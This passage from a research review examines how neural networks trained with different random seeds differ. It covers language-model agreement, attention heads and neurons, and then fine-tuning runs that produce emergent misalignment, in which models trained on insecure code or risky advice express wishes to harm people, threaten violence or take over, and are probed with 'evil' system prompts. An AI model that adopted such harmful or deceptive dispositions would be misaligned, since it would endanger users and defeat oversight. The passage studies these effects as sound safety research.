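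The evidence on starting weights is easier to interpret than the evidence on weight decay. Changing the starting weights does not change the objective, so different outcomes show that the objective has more than one solution. Weight decay adds a term to the loss, so networks trained with different amounts of it minimise different quantities. It also keeps the weights small, which raises the effective learning rate in networks with normalisation layers. An experiment that varies weight decay while holding the effective learning rate constant would show how much of its influence on the learned rule comes from the penalty itself.

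## How much language models differ from seed to seed

Training runs that use the same data mix, learning rate and optimizer can still differ in their random seed. Measuring the seed's effect on a language model requires training the model several times, which is expensive, so most of the evidence comes from small models.

Several public collections let researchers compare language models trained with different seeds. MultiBERT contains 25 finished versions of BERT, five of them with checkpoints from earlier in training. In 2021 Siddharth Karamcheti and colleagues released five runs of GPT-2 at each of two sizes. The most detailed collection, *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), adds nine runs to the original Pythia model at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. The seed changed the starting weights and how documents were packed into batches, while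 the text (about 300 billion tokens) and all the settings stayed the same. Each run has 154 checkpoints.

### What stays the same in ten runs

On multiple-choice tests, runs of the same size nearly always reached similar accuracy. To find out whether they also gave the same answers, van der Wal and colleagues compared each run with the original one using Cohen's κ:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of questions on which two runs agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. κ rose to about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there until training ended at step 143,000. If a test has four options and both runs choose each equally often, p_e is 0.25, and a κ of 0.5 means that the runs agree on 62.5 per cent of the questions, even if they are equally accurate.

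Agreement was highest when the models had learned least. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that all the runs first settled on the same wrong answers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) reports a similar rise and fall. It compares different runs' next-token probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. All runs began with nearly uniform predictions, which then converged sharply, diverged sharply and slowly converged again. Larger models reconverged faster, and the smaller ones never did.

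Runs probably agree early in training because models first learn how common each word is, which is the same in every run, and only later learn to use context. Fehlauer and colleagues also found that runs agreed more reliably on frequent words and function words, such as "the", than on rare words and content words.

Van der Wal and colleagues also used probes, which are small classifiers that predict a property from a model's activations. They tested seven properties, including parts of speech, names and sentiment. At every model size, the probes' performance began to improve around training step 1,000 and levelled off around step 10,000, with little variation between seeds. The curves for different sizes were almost parallel, with average correlations of 0.94 to 0.99.

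This is evidence that the runs learn the same kinds of information on the same schedule, but it provides little evidence about which components hold it. The probes take weighted sums of activations, so they would work equally well on the weather network A and its rotated copy B.

### Runs that go wrong

Only two of the 50 runs fell more than two standard deviations from the average for their size on any of the four tests used for this check. Both had 410 million weights, and in both the training loss suddenly spiked and accuracy dropped.

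The weights of these two runs had become unusual long before their scores did. Van der Wal and colleagues summarised each checkpoint with statistics such as the size and variance of the weights, then fitted a model that sorts the checkpoints into five states. Normal runs passed through the states in order, but the two outliers entered the third state too early, skipped the fourth and later returned to states they had already left. Models fitted to most of the smaller networks could also identify the two failed runs. But a reliable prediction needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, which was too late to save much computing time.

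The states are less useful for explaining ordinary differences between seeds. At 410 million weights, the number of checkpoints in each state accounted for 99 per cent of the variance in final performance, but most of that variance came from the two failures. At the other four sizes, the figure ranged from 3 to 75 per cent. The five counts always add up to 154, so only four are independent. With ten runs, even random counts would account for about 44 per cent (4/9) of the variance on average.

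Failures can be more common than two in fifty. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) trained eight transformers on web text using what it describes as an ordinary recipe, and three failed. Their perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5, compared with 19.0 to 19.7 for the other five. The failed models also looked easier to interpret on the paper's measures, so a researcher who chose the run that was easiest to interpret, without checking how well it predicted text, could end up studying a failed model.

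These runs are too few to estimate precisely how often training fails. Two failures in ten, as in the largest PolyPythias models, are compatible with a true failure rate of about 3 to 56 per cent.

### Heads that attend to the previous token

A more specific test of stability is whether a known component appears in every run. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, searched for heads that attend to the previous token, which form the first half of an induction circuit. If A(i, j) is the share of attention that token i gives to token j, a head's score on a sentence of n tokens is

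R = (1/(n − 1)) Σ A(i, i − 1)

where i runs from 2 to n. A head that always attends to the previous token scores 1.

Trott used nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes and 16 checkpoints per run, and recorded the highest-scoring head at each checkpoint. These heads appeared at about the same time in all runs, around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. The training step alone accounted for 95 per cent of the variation across all seeds and sizes. In larger models the heads formed slightly earlier and faster, and reached higher scores. The curves of two runs had an average correlation of 0.99 if the models were the same size and 0.95 if they weren't. The shared onset is better evidence than these correlations, because any two curves that stay flat and then rise once at a similar time will correlate strongly.

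The heads were less consistent in where they formed. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others. When Trott changed the measure, dividing a head's attention to the previous token by its attention to the current one, the findings about timing held but those about position changed.

A researcher who finds a previous-token head in one Pythia run can thus expect to find one in another, but will have to search for it again. A circuit's position can vary even when it does the same job. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), small transformers trained on sequences of nested brackets usually relied on the second layer's attention to handle brackets that were far apart, but one seed produced a network that used the first layer's instead and was about as accurate.

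Trott distinguishes five ways circuits in two models can correspond: in function, position, when they develop, how they connect to other components, and where they lie in weight space. The Pythia study covers only timing and position. Attention patterns alone can't establish function, because one head might copy the identity of the previous token, which an induction head needs, while another with the same pattern copies only whether that token was a comma.

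### All heads in 26 configurations

Bali and colleagues compared every head instead of searching for one known type. They trained 26 configurations of GPT-like models with 2, 4, 8 or 12 layers, some without feedforward blocks, using either Adam or AdamW. They trained each smaller configuration 50 times and each of the two 12-layer ones, which are the size of GPT-2 small, five times. A head gets a stability score of 1 if every other run has a head with the same attention pattern in the same layer.

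In an eight-layer model with eight heads per layer, average stability was 1.0 in layer 1 but about 0.70 in layer 5. In all the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was between 40 and 80 per cent of the way through. The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models.

Heads in the middle layers also differed most from the other heads in their own layer, which complicates the comparison. If all the heads in layer 1 attended mainly to the current token, any head from another run would match any of them well, and stability would be close to 1 even if the heads copied different information. Comparing each layer's stability with the average similarity of heads within that layer would show how much of the dip in the middle remains.

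The residual stream was more consistent across runs than the heads. Bali and colleagues suggest this is why runs with different heads can still make similar predictions. However, they measured the residual stream with centered kernel alignment (CKA) and the heads with cosines, which are not directly comparable. With only 100 prompts, CKA may also be high by chance. Gröger and colleagues' shuffling procedure could test for this.

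Differences between runs matter more if the unstable heads are important, so Bali and colleagues switched off each head in one run per configuration and recorded how much perplexity rose. Within each layer, they correlated this rise with stability. The correlations became more negative in deeper layers, meaning that the unstable heads there tended to be more important. The trend is noisy because most layers have only 8 or 16 heads. With eight heads, chance alone would produce correlations of around 0.4 in either direction.

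Layers with larger query weights, which determine what a head looks for, tended to be less stable. The correlation was negative in all 18 configurations with at least four layers, though it ranged from −0.96 to −0.03 and each value is based on at most 12 layers. This led Bali and colleagues to test AdamW, whose weight decay keeps weights small. AdamW made heads clearly more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all models without feedforward blocks, but helped little in the shallower models with feedforward blocks. The gain in stability came with almost no change in perplexity.

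### Why weight decay might have opposite effects

Kwok and colleagues' perturbation test on image networks may be evidence of the opposite, that weight decay makes networks less stable, but their paper contradicts itself on this point. Even if weight decay did have that effect on those networks, the two findings may be compatible.

Bali and colleagues compared runs with unrelated starting weights, while Kwok and colleagues compared two copies of the same network. Weight decay gradually erases the influence of the starting weights, which should make unrelated runs more alike. But two copies share their starting weights, so losing that influence could let them drift apart. Weight decay can also raise the effective learning rate, which may amplify small perturbations.

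The studies also differ in architecture and in what they measured. The difference in measurement matters because two networks can have similar attention patterns and still have a high loss barrier between them. To test the explanation, one could train small transformers with and without weight decay, from both identical and unrelated starting weights, and measure head stability and loss barriers in every case.

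### Neurons that recur

Single neurons are much less consistent than attention patterns would suggest. An early measurement comes from Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. They recorded the activations of every neuron in five GPT-2 runs on 100 million tokens. For each neuron xᵢ in one run, they found the most strongly correlated neuron yⱼ in each of the other four. They then repeated the search after randomly rotating the activations of each layer in the other runs, which shows how good a match chance would provide. The difference is the excess correlation:

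excess(i) = average over runs of [ max corr(xᵢ, yⱼ) − max corr(xᵢ, rotated yⱼ) ]

Gurnee and colleagues counted a neuron as universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. For example, a neuron with an average best match of 0.85 and a baseline of 0.3 would qualify. In the medium-sized GPT-2, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons met this threshold, a little over 1 per cent. The share was also about 1 per cent in a Pythia model with 160 million weights, but it was 4.16 per cent in GPT-2 small, a difference that surprised them. They acknowledge that they had no principled reason for choosing this exact threshold, so the exact percentages matter less than the overall finding that strong matches are rare.

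One of the five medium-sized GPT-2 runs has a known fault, and *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) leaves it out for that reason. The fault probably doesn't explain the low share. For the average neuron, the best match in the most similar of the other runs was only 0.049 higher than in the least similar one, so no single run stood out by much.

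The neurons that did recur were usually inactive but occasionally responded very strongly, and most had a clear interpretation. Some responded to a particular letter, to a comma just before the current token, or to medical text. Others mainly affected the output, for example by making the model less likely to predict years between 1700 and 2050. Most of the recurring neurons matched a neuron at a similar depth in the other runs.

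A follow-up on the same GPT-2 runs, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), found that such neurons appear early in training and become steadily more common, especially in deeper layers. More than 80 per cent of them still counted as universal at later checkpoints. Switching them off raised the loss significantly, so the models use them.

Because only 1 to 5 per cent of neurons have a match, an explanation of a single neuron in one run usually can't be applied to a counterpart in the next. This doesn't mean that the other 95 to 99 per cent of what a model represents is specific to its seed. Two runs could represent the same property along different directions, each spread over many neurons, and this search would find no match.

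### Runs that fall into two groups

Models with similar average scores can also differ greatly in a particular skill. These differences are relevant to a dispute about why some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. One side thinks a model must reach a minimum size before it can learn the skill. The other attributes the jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which counts a long sum with one wrong digit as entirely wrong and so hides gradual progress for a long time.

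Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) give a third explanation in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They argue that the odds of learning a skill can rise gradually even though each run either learns it or doesn't. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one with high accuracy on the 40-digit sums and one with low accuracy. As the models grew, the most common result jumped from low to high accuracy, but the share of runs with more than 20 per cent accuracy mostly rose gradually.

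An example with invented proportions shows how this works. Suppose that every run in the high group scores 90 per cent and every run in the low group scores 5 per cent:

| Model size | Runs in the high group | Average accuracy | Most common result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Medium | 40% | 39% | 5% |
| Large | 60% | 56% | 90% |
| Very large | 90% | 81.5% | 90% |

The average score rises fairly evenly with size, but a developer who trains one model of each size sees only scores of 5 or 90 per cent. With these proportions, about 68 per cent of such series would contain a single sudden jump, which could come at any of the three increases in size. In another 28 per cent, a larger model would at some point do worse than a smaller one. In the remaining 4 per cent, all four models would be in the same group.

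In a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found that making models wider lowered their average accuracy at some sizes. The successful runs kept improving, so the average fell only because fewer runs succeeded.

Models still had to reach a minimum size. Those with one layer never learned to add longer numbers, however wide they were. The high-scoring group of runs appeared abruptly at three layers, or at two heads per layer, but the majority of runs succeeded only at larger sizes. A researcher who trains one model per size could therefore greatly overestimate the size a skill requires.

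The runs still clustered when Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens. This measure changes smoothly as the model improves, so all-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain the two groups.

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so they approximated separate runs with Qwen2.5, a family of open models. They replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights, 80 times for each setting, and continued training on a mix of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test. The results for the model with 500 million weights depended on how much of the mix came from MMLU:

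| Share of MMLU in the mix | Accuracy of the 80 versions |
|---|---|
| 5% | Mostly near 0% |
| 10% | One group near 0%, another at 25% or more |
| More than 20% | All around 25% or more |

Guessing among four options gives 25 per cent, so the groups differ mainly in whether a model answers in the required format. The models also split into two groups by their loss on the correct answers, but not by their loss on ordinary text.

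With 10 per cent MMLU, all 80 versions of a model with 1.5 billion weights scored around 25 per cent or more. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to size, but they also trained the larger model for five passes through the data and the smaller one for two, which may explain part of the difference. The 80 versions share most of their pre-trained weights, so this experiment can't show how much full training runs would vary.

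They also trained models from scratch on the question-forming task that Qin and colleagues used to study the data mix, with 80 seeds per setting. When 90 per cent of the relevant sentences favoured the hierarchical rule, three-layer models clustered around 70 per cent accuracy and seldom applied either rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100 per cent and a few scored 0, so the larger models applied a rule more consistently but did not all learn the same one.

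These experiments compare behaviour, so the two groups might not have different circuits. Biderman and colleagues cite two other studies that link such clusters to different valleys in the loss landscape and different internal mechanisms.

All of this is compatible with the consistency of the PolyPythias runs, because their test scores average over questions that require many different skills. Runs that have acquired different skills can get different questions right and still have equal averages. A κ of 0.5 is low enough to allow many such differences.

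### Larger models

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured two effects of the seed separately in models with 300 million weights. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the order of the data varied and 0.0082 when both did. Each figure comes from five runs, too few to show whether the three differ. This matches Summers and Dinneen's finding that any one source of randomness alone produces nearly as much variation as all of them together.

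Disagreement between seeds shrinks as models grow, but slowly. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured it in Pythia and two other public families with several seeds, DataDecide and Delphi. They combined the predictions q₁ to q_S of S runs into one prediction q̄ by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities and rescaling the result to sum to 1. The disagreement is then

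spread = (1/S) Σ KL(q̄ ‖ q_s)

If the next word can only be "yes" or "no", and two runs assign probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 to "yes", the combined probability of "yes" is 0.67 and the spread is about 0.05. Runs that agree completely have a spread of 0.

Disagreement between seeds fell roughly as N^(−γ), where N is the number of weights and γ was between about 0.14 and 0.20 for these model families. A model ten times as large would have 28 to 37 per cent less disagreement. Disagreement fell more slowly for tokens that were hard to predict, and it was higher on specialised material such as chess games and formal proofs than on web text. In a family of small models that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained themselves, runs disagreed less the longer they had shared their training before branching off.

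Benchmark scores can still vary considerably from seed to seed in models with more than a billion weights. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained models with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, using eight seeds, and reports large differences in accuracy on several tests, even when the data came in the same order. Perplexity was relatively stable. Part of the variation in accuracy may be chance due to finite test sets, and Jordan's method for image networks could estimate how much.

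Variation between seeds can be large enough to change a study's conclusion. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether training on synthetic data before ordinary text improves a model, using three seeds per approach for models with 3 billion weights. All three seeds showed a benefit in every category of practical task. The effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a single seed could have suggested either a small harm or a small benefit.

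The largest known set of repeated pre-training runs appears to be ten runs of Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, which Lovish Madaan and colleagues trained on 210 billion tokens each in 2024. According to van der Wal and colleagues, the checkpoints were still not public in 2025. Trott notes that most models are available from only one seed. The comparisons of heads, neurons and probes described here stop at 410 million weights. At larger sizes, the slow decline in disagreement between seeds has been shown only for predictions, and the internal structures behind them could be converging faster, more slowly or not at all.

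## How fine-tuning runs from one model diverge

Fine-tuning runs from one model all start with the same pre-trained weights, so differences between the results must come from the order of the data, small changes to the examples, the learning rate, the number of steps, or the random starting weights of any parts added for the new task. Loss barriers between the fine-tuned models vary with the checkpoint the runs started from, as they did for MultiBERT and OLMo, but they don't measure what each run has learned to do.

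### Batch order in a same-different task

The order of the data can make a large difference to how a fine-tuned network performs. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) took image networks pretrained with CLIP, a method that matches pictures to captions, and fine-tuned them to decide whether the two objects in a picture were the same. A vision transformer was fine-tuned on random squiggles, then tested on handwritten characters, coloured shapes and photographs of objects. With most of the five seeds it was nearly 100 per cent accurate on all three, but with one seed it did much worse on all three. A ResNet-50 fine-tuned on handwritten characters also did much worse with two of its five seeds than with the others.

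Tartaglini and colleagues conclude that the order of the examples determined whether a network found the general solution, because the pre-trained weights were identical and only the batches were random. This follows only if the small classifier they added to each network also started from the same weights every time and GPU rounding did not affect the outcome.

A network with low accuracy may still represent the same-different relation. The vision transformer fine-tuned on handwritten characters had a median accuracy of only 55.3 per cent on squiggles, close to guessing. Yet it typically scored a random "same" picture higher than a random "different" one about 93 per cent of the time. It could largely tell the two kinds apart, but its cut-off between them was in the wrong place.

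Data order also matters outside fine-tuning. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports that data order and starting weights affected out-of-distribution accuracy about equally, and that neither affected in-distribution accuracy. It cites a 2020 study of BERT that found the two had comparable effects during fine-tuning, where only the new output layer starts from random weights.

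The choice of pre-trained model can matter more than the fine-tuning seed. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) fine-tuned seven models with different pre-training seeds, using 14 fine-tuning seeds for each. Models in the two best groups never scored below 0.31 for generalisation, and those in the worst group never scored above 0.10. The fine-tuning seed could change the outcome only for models near the boundary. Pre-training loss didn't explain the differences, since they remained when 266 models started fine-tuning from checkpoints with almost the same loss.

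### Emergent misalignment with two seeds

The most studied case in language models is emergent misalignment, broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Jan Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025, after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model's answers to questions unrelated to programming sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world.

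Training examples of insecure code fit both a narrow rule, "write insecure code", and a broad one, "behave badly", so they underdetermine which rule a model learns. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested how reliably models learn the broad rule. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion weights. For each open model and each of two seeds, they trained one version on insecure code and another on secure code.

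The runs used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model and trains a much smaller set of added weights. In the standard version, one of the two matrices added to each layer starts at zero, so all runs begin with identical outputs. The seed can still affect the other matrix's initial values and the order of the data.

The models then completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times each, and another language model scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. For "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", one model trained on secure code wrote "end the friendship". Its counterpart trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun. Schreiber and Goldstein counted a model as emergently misaligned if the insecure version scored significantly lower than the secure one. Five open models met this criterion with at least one seed:

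| Model | Gap in alignment score, seed 100 | Gap, seed 200 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

Only the first two were consistently misaligned. Six others showed no emergent misalignment with either seed. The remaining model showed none with seed 100, and its alignment data for seed 200 were missing.

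Two seeds are too few to classify a model with confidence. A model that becomes misaligned in half of its runs has a one-in-four chance of looking consistent and the same chance of looking immune. The significance test also exaggerates some differences. With seed 100, Llama-3.1-70B narrowly missed the 0.05 cut-off (p = 0.051).

The size of the gaps is more informative. For DeepSeek-V3.1, it differed by 1.36 points between seeds, more than the entire gap in Qwen3-235B. However, each gap compares two fine-tuned models, so variation in the secure version also contributes to this difference. Seed 200 produced the larger gap in all five models. If it set the same data order for each model, that order may have been especially harmful, but the same seed would produce the larger gap in all five models by chance one time in 16.

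### Stopping early and lowering the learning rate

Schreiber and Goldstein argue that emergent misalignment comes from training for too long. They saved checkpoints during the roughly 40 steps of fine-tuning and looked for the last one at which the insecure version was not significantly less aligned than the secure one. They measured how much of the coding task the model had learned by then as

progress = (S_start − S_now) / (S_start − S_end)

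where S is a score for the security of the model's code, which falls as it learns to write insecure code. In five of the seven misaligned runs, progress at this checkpoint was at least 90 per cent, and the average over all seven was 93 per cent.

The right moment to stop fine-tuning depended on the seed. With one seed, Qwen3-235B was still safe at step 24, when it had learned 96.6 per cent of the task. With the other, the last safe checkpoint was step 12, at 75.1 per cent. A developer therefore can't rely on a number of steps that was safe in one run to be safe in the next.

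Results on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, differed even more between seeds. The table shows how much of the coding task two models had learned when early stopping could last have prevented a significant drop in truthfulness:

| Model | Seed 100 | Seed 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0% | 93.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 100% | 5.9% |

With one seed, each model became less truthful almost from the start; with the other, it did so only after mastering the task. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that when truthfulness drops early, the model is learning something general, such as "be deceptive", and produces insecure code as one instance of it. When it drops late, they think the model learns the narrow task first and generalises only with further training. If so, the seed affects which rule a model learns first, but the evidence for this is entirely behavioural.

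"Safe" here means only that a test with 720 completions per model found no significant difference. Schreiber and Goldstein also tried to bring out hidden misalignment with system prompts that told the model to be malicious or evil, or mentioned insecure code. With these prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43 to 48 per cent of the time, closer to the fully trained version (52 to 53 per cent) than to the secure one (21 to 27 per cent). Under the "evil" prompt, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 45 per cent of the time, closer to its secure version (36 per cent) than to the fully trained one (74 per cent). Early stopping may therefore have prevented misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1 but only hidden it in Qwen3-235B.

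The evidence on learning rates is thinner. OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't provide checkpoints from the middle of training, so Schreiber and Goldstein cut the learning rate for GPT-4o to 0.03 times the default. The gap between the insecure and secure versions fell from 2.38 to 0.56 points, and the model kept 97.7 per cent of its performance on the coding task. They tried only one reduced rate on one model. The result fits the finding that higher learning rates overwrite more pre-trained features, but it doesn't show which features, if any, the lower rate preserved.

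### Which properties of the data matter

Early stopping worked much less well when the training data was reckless medical advice. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned the 12 open models on this data, all became misaligned, including one with only 4 billion weights. Early stopping could not keep any of them aligned while preserving at least 90 per cent of the reduction in training loss. This may be partly because the alignment test covers human safety, which is close to the subject of the training data. Still, switching from code to medical advice had a more consistent effect than switching between the two seeds.

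Even an apparently minor property of the data can change the result. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky, then safe, then risky financial advice. They used 6,000 questions, each with one risky and one safe answer. The first risky phase caused misalignment, but about 40 examples of safe advice removed most of it. The second risky phase did not bring it back, as though the model had become resistant.

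The length of the answers was responsible. The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the realigned model became misaligned again when it was trained on risky advice again. The experiment doesn't explain why length had this effect, but it shows that a dataset and its control can differ in more ways than the researcher intended.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found that safe data restored alignment much more generally. They varied the subject of the examples (medicine, finance or sports) separately from the task (advice, tutoring, critique or summarising). Safe examples from most of the 12 combinations reduced misalignment to nearly zero, whatever task had caused it. This is compatible with the result on answer length, because Askin and colleagues tested whether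 models recover, whereas Rao and colleagues' original result was surprising because the recovery was so fast and lasting.

Misalignment spread less evenly and was usually strongest on questions with the same task as the training examples. The subject mattered less. For example, a model trained on bad tutoring gave more bad answers to tutoring questions on other subjects than a model trained on bad critiques did. The measured rate of misalignment therefore depends on how closely the evaluation questions resemble the fine-tuning task.

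### The search for an alternative solution

If fine-tuning can lead to either a narrow or a broad rule, a different learning-rate schedule might favour the narrow one. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice. Some schedules lowered the learning rate smoothly, with warm-ups of 5, 30 or 80 steps out of about 300. Others restarted the learning rate or cycled it up and down.

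They looked for pairs of runs in which run A had a lower training loss than run B but behaved better on other subjects. Their measure was the largest such difference:

max over pairs with loss(A) < loss(B) of [ score(A) − score(B) ]

Because the measure compares the most extreme pair of runs, noise alone can make the difference large. The difference of 16 to 17 points out of 100 on 24 questions from Betley and colleagues' work may therefore not be evidence of an alternative solution. On general user questions, the difference in harmlessness fell from 18.8 points with 24 questions to 4.1 with 200. On questions designed to test for harmful answers, it fell from 15.7 points with 24 questions to 2.1 with 320. The same caution applies to Rao and colleagues' experiments, which used only eight questions.

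Zhang and colleagues conclude that none of the schedules led to a clearly better-aligned model at a similar or lower loss. Models with lower training loss were generally more misaligned. They also cite a 2026 paper in which Anna Soligo and colleagues found that training reaches the general form of misalignment much more easily than a narrow one.

This seems to conflict with the success of early stopping and the reduced learning rate, but Schreiber and Goldstein compared models with nearly the same task performance, while Zhang and colleagues compared models with similar training loss. A model can perform a task almost perfectly while its loss is still falling, because it can keep becoming more confident in answers it already gets right. Stopping early or taking smaller steps may work simply because training ends at a higher loss, before misalignment has developed. One could test this by training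 open models comparable to GPT-4o at several learning rates and comparing their alignment at equal loss.

The search covered one model and one dataset. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their runs may have reached the same minimum, or different minima that all produce misalignment. Measuring the loss barriers between the runs could help distinguish these possibilities.

They also found that the model's activations before fine-tuning partly predict how it will behave afterwards. For each evaluation question, they computed the squared projection (a · d)² of the activation vector a on each of 150 random directions d. A linear model fitted to these values explained 20 to 50 per cent of the variation in alignment scores between held-out questions. This helps predict which questions will draw harmful answers, but not which of two seeds will produce the more harmful model.

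### What researchers found inside the models

Two models with similar rates of misalignment can behave differently, so a similar rate doesn't show that they share an internal structure. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (*Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Some models with almost the same overall rate had very different profiles across the eight behaviours. The study used one seed per combination of model and dataset, so it can't show how much a profile changes from run to run.

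Like the comparisons by Schreiber and Goldstein and by Askin and colleagues, these measurements cover only outputs. Rao and colleagues, by contrast, also followed the LoRA weights v during training. They measured how sharply the weights changed direction around step t by

cos(v_{t−5} − v_t, v_{t+5} − v_t)

which is −1 if the weights move in a straight line and +1 if they turn back on themselves. Edward Turner and colleagues had reported in 2025 that a sharp change of this kind accompanies emergent misalignment. Rao and colleagues saw one near step 200 of the first phase, but it didn't coincide with a change in behaviour. In later phases the measure rose and fell repeatedly, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

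Zhang and colleagues found more regularity in the activations, which fine-tuning shifted in similar directions for training and evaluation questions. They could reconstruct the shifts for evaluation questions from the 128 main directions of change for training questions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.7 to 0.9. The more a question's activations had overlapped with those of the training questions before fine-tuning, the more similar its shift tended to be.

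Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for the components responsible. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations, then applied the same procedure to each model:

1. Take 50 prompts, each with an aligned and a misaligned answer, and subtract the average activations for the aligned answers from those for the misaligned ones. This gives a direction in the residual stream associated with misalignment.
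2. Copy the output of one attention head from the fine-tuned model into the original model, and measure how far this moves the activations at layer 23 towards that direction.
3. Repeat this for all 368 heads in the earlier layers and keep the five with the largest effect.

Three heads were in the top five for all three models. If each top five had been a random selection, the expected number of heads common to all three would have been about 0.001. Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the output of each model's five heads with that of the original model while it answered nine other prompts, 16 times each:

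| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers, all heads intact | Five selected heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The researchers also moved the outputs of the three shared heads from one fine-tuned model to another. On nine pairs of fixed answers, the transplanted outputs restored on average 59 to 119 per cent of the effect that the receiving model's own heads had on its preference for the misaligned answer.

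The three models therefore share some heads that contribute to misalignment and can partly stand in for one another. Haseeb and Tahir don't claim to have found a complete circuit or shown that the computations are identical, and all three models still gave some misaligned answers after the replacement. The medical model also generated all the answers used to find the heads, which may have made the models look more alike.

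All three fine-tuning runs used the same original model and seed, so the experiment shows agreement across training data but not across seeds. Schreiber and Goldstein varied the seed and saw behaviour change, but they didn't examine the models' internals. The studies of emergent misalignment that examined internals didn't compare models that differed only in their seed. Llama-3.1-70B would be a good model for that comparison because its two seeds gave such different results. Researchers could fine-tune it many times on insecure code and check whether the same heads matter in every misaligned run, and what those heads do in the runs that stay aligned.

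## How far interpretability results can be reproduced

Retraining a model can change its internal structure, so a finding about the original may not hold for the retrained model. For example, many attention heads in the middle layers of small GPT-like models have no close counterpart in a model trained with a different random seed. Two people who study the same trained model may also report different features or circuits, because some interpretability tools start from random weights of their own and others depend on a set of examples that the researcher picks. Even if a tool always returns the same explanation, other explanations may fit the model equally well.

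When sparse autoencoders trained on two models find different features, the difference may come from the models, from the training of the autoencoders, or from both. A researcher can't attribute it to the models without also training two autoencoders on one of them and comparing their features.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for more meaningful units. It takes the activation vector h from one layer of a model and computes

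z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The vector z usually has many more entries than h, but the function σ sets nearly all of them to zero. Each entry of z is a latent. When a latent is active, it adds its own direction, a column of W_dec, to the reconstruction ĥ. The set of all these directions is the dictionary, and researchers usually treat each latent with its direction as one feature of the model. Training minimises

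‖h − ĥ‖² + α · R(z)

where R penalises large or numerous activations. In the older ReLU version, R is the sum of the entries of z. The newer TopK version keeps the k largest entries, sets the rest to zero and needs no penalty. Because the loss isn't convex, different seeds can lead to different dictionaries.

### Matching two dictionaries

Like neurons, latents have no natural order, so a comparison has to pair them up first, usually by the cosine between their directions. If each latent simply gets its most similar partner, several can share one, as with attention heads. One-to-one assignment avoids this by choosing the pairing with the highest total cosine, which the Hungarian algorithm finds efficiently. Suppose two tiny dictionaries have these cosines:

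| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| a₂ | 0.85 | 0.10 |

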